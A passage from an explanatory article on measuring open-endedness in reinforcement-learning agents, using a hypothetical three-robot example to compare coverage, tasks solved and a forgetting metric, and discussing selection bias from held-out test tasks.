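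With eight machines, the bit-equivalent can never exceed 3 bits, because 3 bits are enough to name any machine. An agent could gain unlimited information by learning a machine's exact payout, but only 3 bits could ever help it choose. Zhu and Van Roy contrast this with an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount, with only about one in six raising it. An agent that sticks to the first 100 switches can use at most 100 bits, but one that widens its range at the right pace keeps gaining useful information.

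Nobody can verify from a finite run that any of these definitions is met, because all three concern an unlimited future. But an engineer can approximate the definition by Hughes and colleagues by choosing a prediction model as the observer, training it on part of the record and checking whether its errors form the pattern in the table. Human or language-model judges could also act as observers. For Sigaud and colleagues' definition, the engineer can choose a rule for which goals are new and then count them. The bit-equivalent requires a reward and a known probability for each possible environment, so it is useful for proofs about bandits but doesn't yet apply to a robot without a task reward.

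*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) defines open-endedness by what an agent can build from a small set of reusable operations. It criticizes systems like POET for reusing whole skills without breaking them into parts. The paper's definition would make it easier to tell a new skill from a variant of an old one, but researchers would first have to identify the operations inside a trained agent.

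### Three runs with rising coverage

A hypothetical example shows how the indicators can conflict. Three robots explore identical workshops, each divided into 100 zones, and earn a reward for prediction error. After every million steps, engineers test a copy of each robot on 20 held-out tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking two boxes. Robot A keeps learning, robot B wanders, and robot C learns and then forgets.

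| Steps | A: coverage | A: tasks solved | B: coverage | B: tasks solved | C: coverage | C: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 2 | 22% | 2 | 21% | 2 |
| 2 million | 41% | 6 | 45% | 2 | 43% | 7 |
| 3 million | 58% | 10 | 66% | 3 | 61% | 11 |
| 4 million | 72% | 13 | 84% | 2 | 75% | 4 |

Robot B has the highest coverage throughout because it never stops to handle anything. The intrinsic reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in all three runs, but for different reasons. Robot A has learned how objects move, B has drifted into emptier zones, and C's model fits the zones C visited most recently.

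To measure forgetting, the engineers compare each task's current score $s_k(t)$ with its best score so far and average the losses over all $K$ tasks:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\max_{t' \le t} s_k(t') - s_k(t)\Bigr).$$

A solved task scores 1 and an unsolved one 0. Robot C has solved 11 different tasks at some point but now solves only 4 of them, so it has lost 7 of the 20 tasks, or 0.35.

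| Indicator after 4 million steps | A | B | C | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Coverage | 72% | 84% | 75% | Nothing useful, since the wanderer leads |
| Tasks ever solved | 13 | 3 | 11 | Learning from wandering, but not from forgetting |
| Median score across tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | A from the others, but not B from C |
| Change in tasks solved since the last test | +3 | −1 | −7 | Steady learning from forgetting, but not clearly from wandering |
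| Forgetting, $F$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Forgetting from the other two |

Like ANNECS, the number of tasks ever solved never goes down, so it hardly distinguishes A from C. The median doesn't distinguish B from C, although C's latest copy has lost skills that B never had. The change since the last test shows C's collapse, but B's loss of one task could be chance.

The engineers need the full record for each task. C would have looked best if they had tested only after 3 million steps, and they would not have known it had learned anything worth saving if they had tested only at the end. If C had replaced its seven lost tasks with seven new ones, its total would still have been 11, and they could have found the loss only by comparing results task by task.

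### Does testing bring the task back?

The conclusion that robot B wandered depends on which tasks were chosen to test it. The robot may have learned the layout of the workshop, and a navigation test might have ranked it first. One could therefore object that held-out tasks bring back the external objective that the agent was supposed to do without.

The usual reply is that training an agent with a task reward changes what it does, while testing it on the task only informs the engineers, as long as the results never reach the agent. Robot A can spend a week on something that lowers its test score but later proves useful, without any pressure to stop. Choosing the tasks still involves a judgment about what is worth learning, but that judgment doesn't steer the agent away from everything else.

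This reply no longer holds once the engineers use the scores to make choices. Suppose they stop robot B, keep C's copy from 3 million steps and start ten more runs with A's settings. The held-out tasks then determine which agents the engineers keep, much as the fitness measure does in an outer loop, so the engineers are selecting for a task reward even though no agent has received one.

Reporting only the best robot also makes the scores unreliable. Suppose 20 robots have learned nothing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 20 tasks by luck. They will solve two tasks each on average, but there is about a 94 per cent chance that the best robot will solve at least four, double the average.

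Researchers can reduce the problem by using one set of tasks to guide choices during training and another for the final test. In XLand, the validation set had 2,900 combinations of world and game, and the test set had 1,678. The validation set excluded worlds and games too similar to those in the test set. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of both sets.

A separate test set gives an unbiased score, but the tasks used for selection still influence what is chosen. The same can happen across a whole field if researchers keep adjusting an intrinsic objective until it does well on the twelve tasks of the Unsupervised RL Benchmark. They are then selecting for those tasks, even though every agent explores without a task reward.
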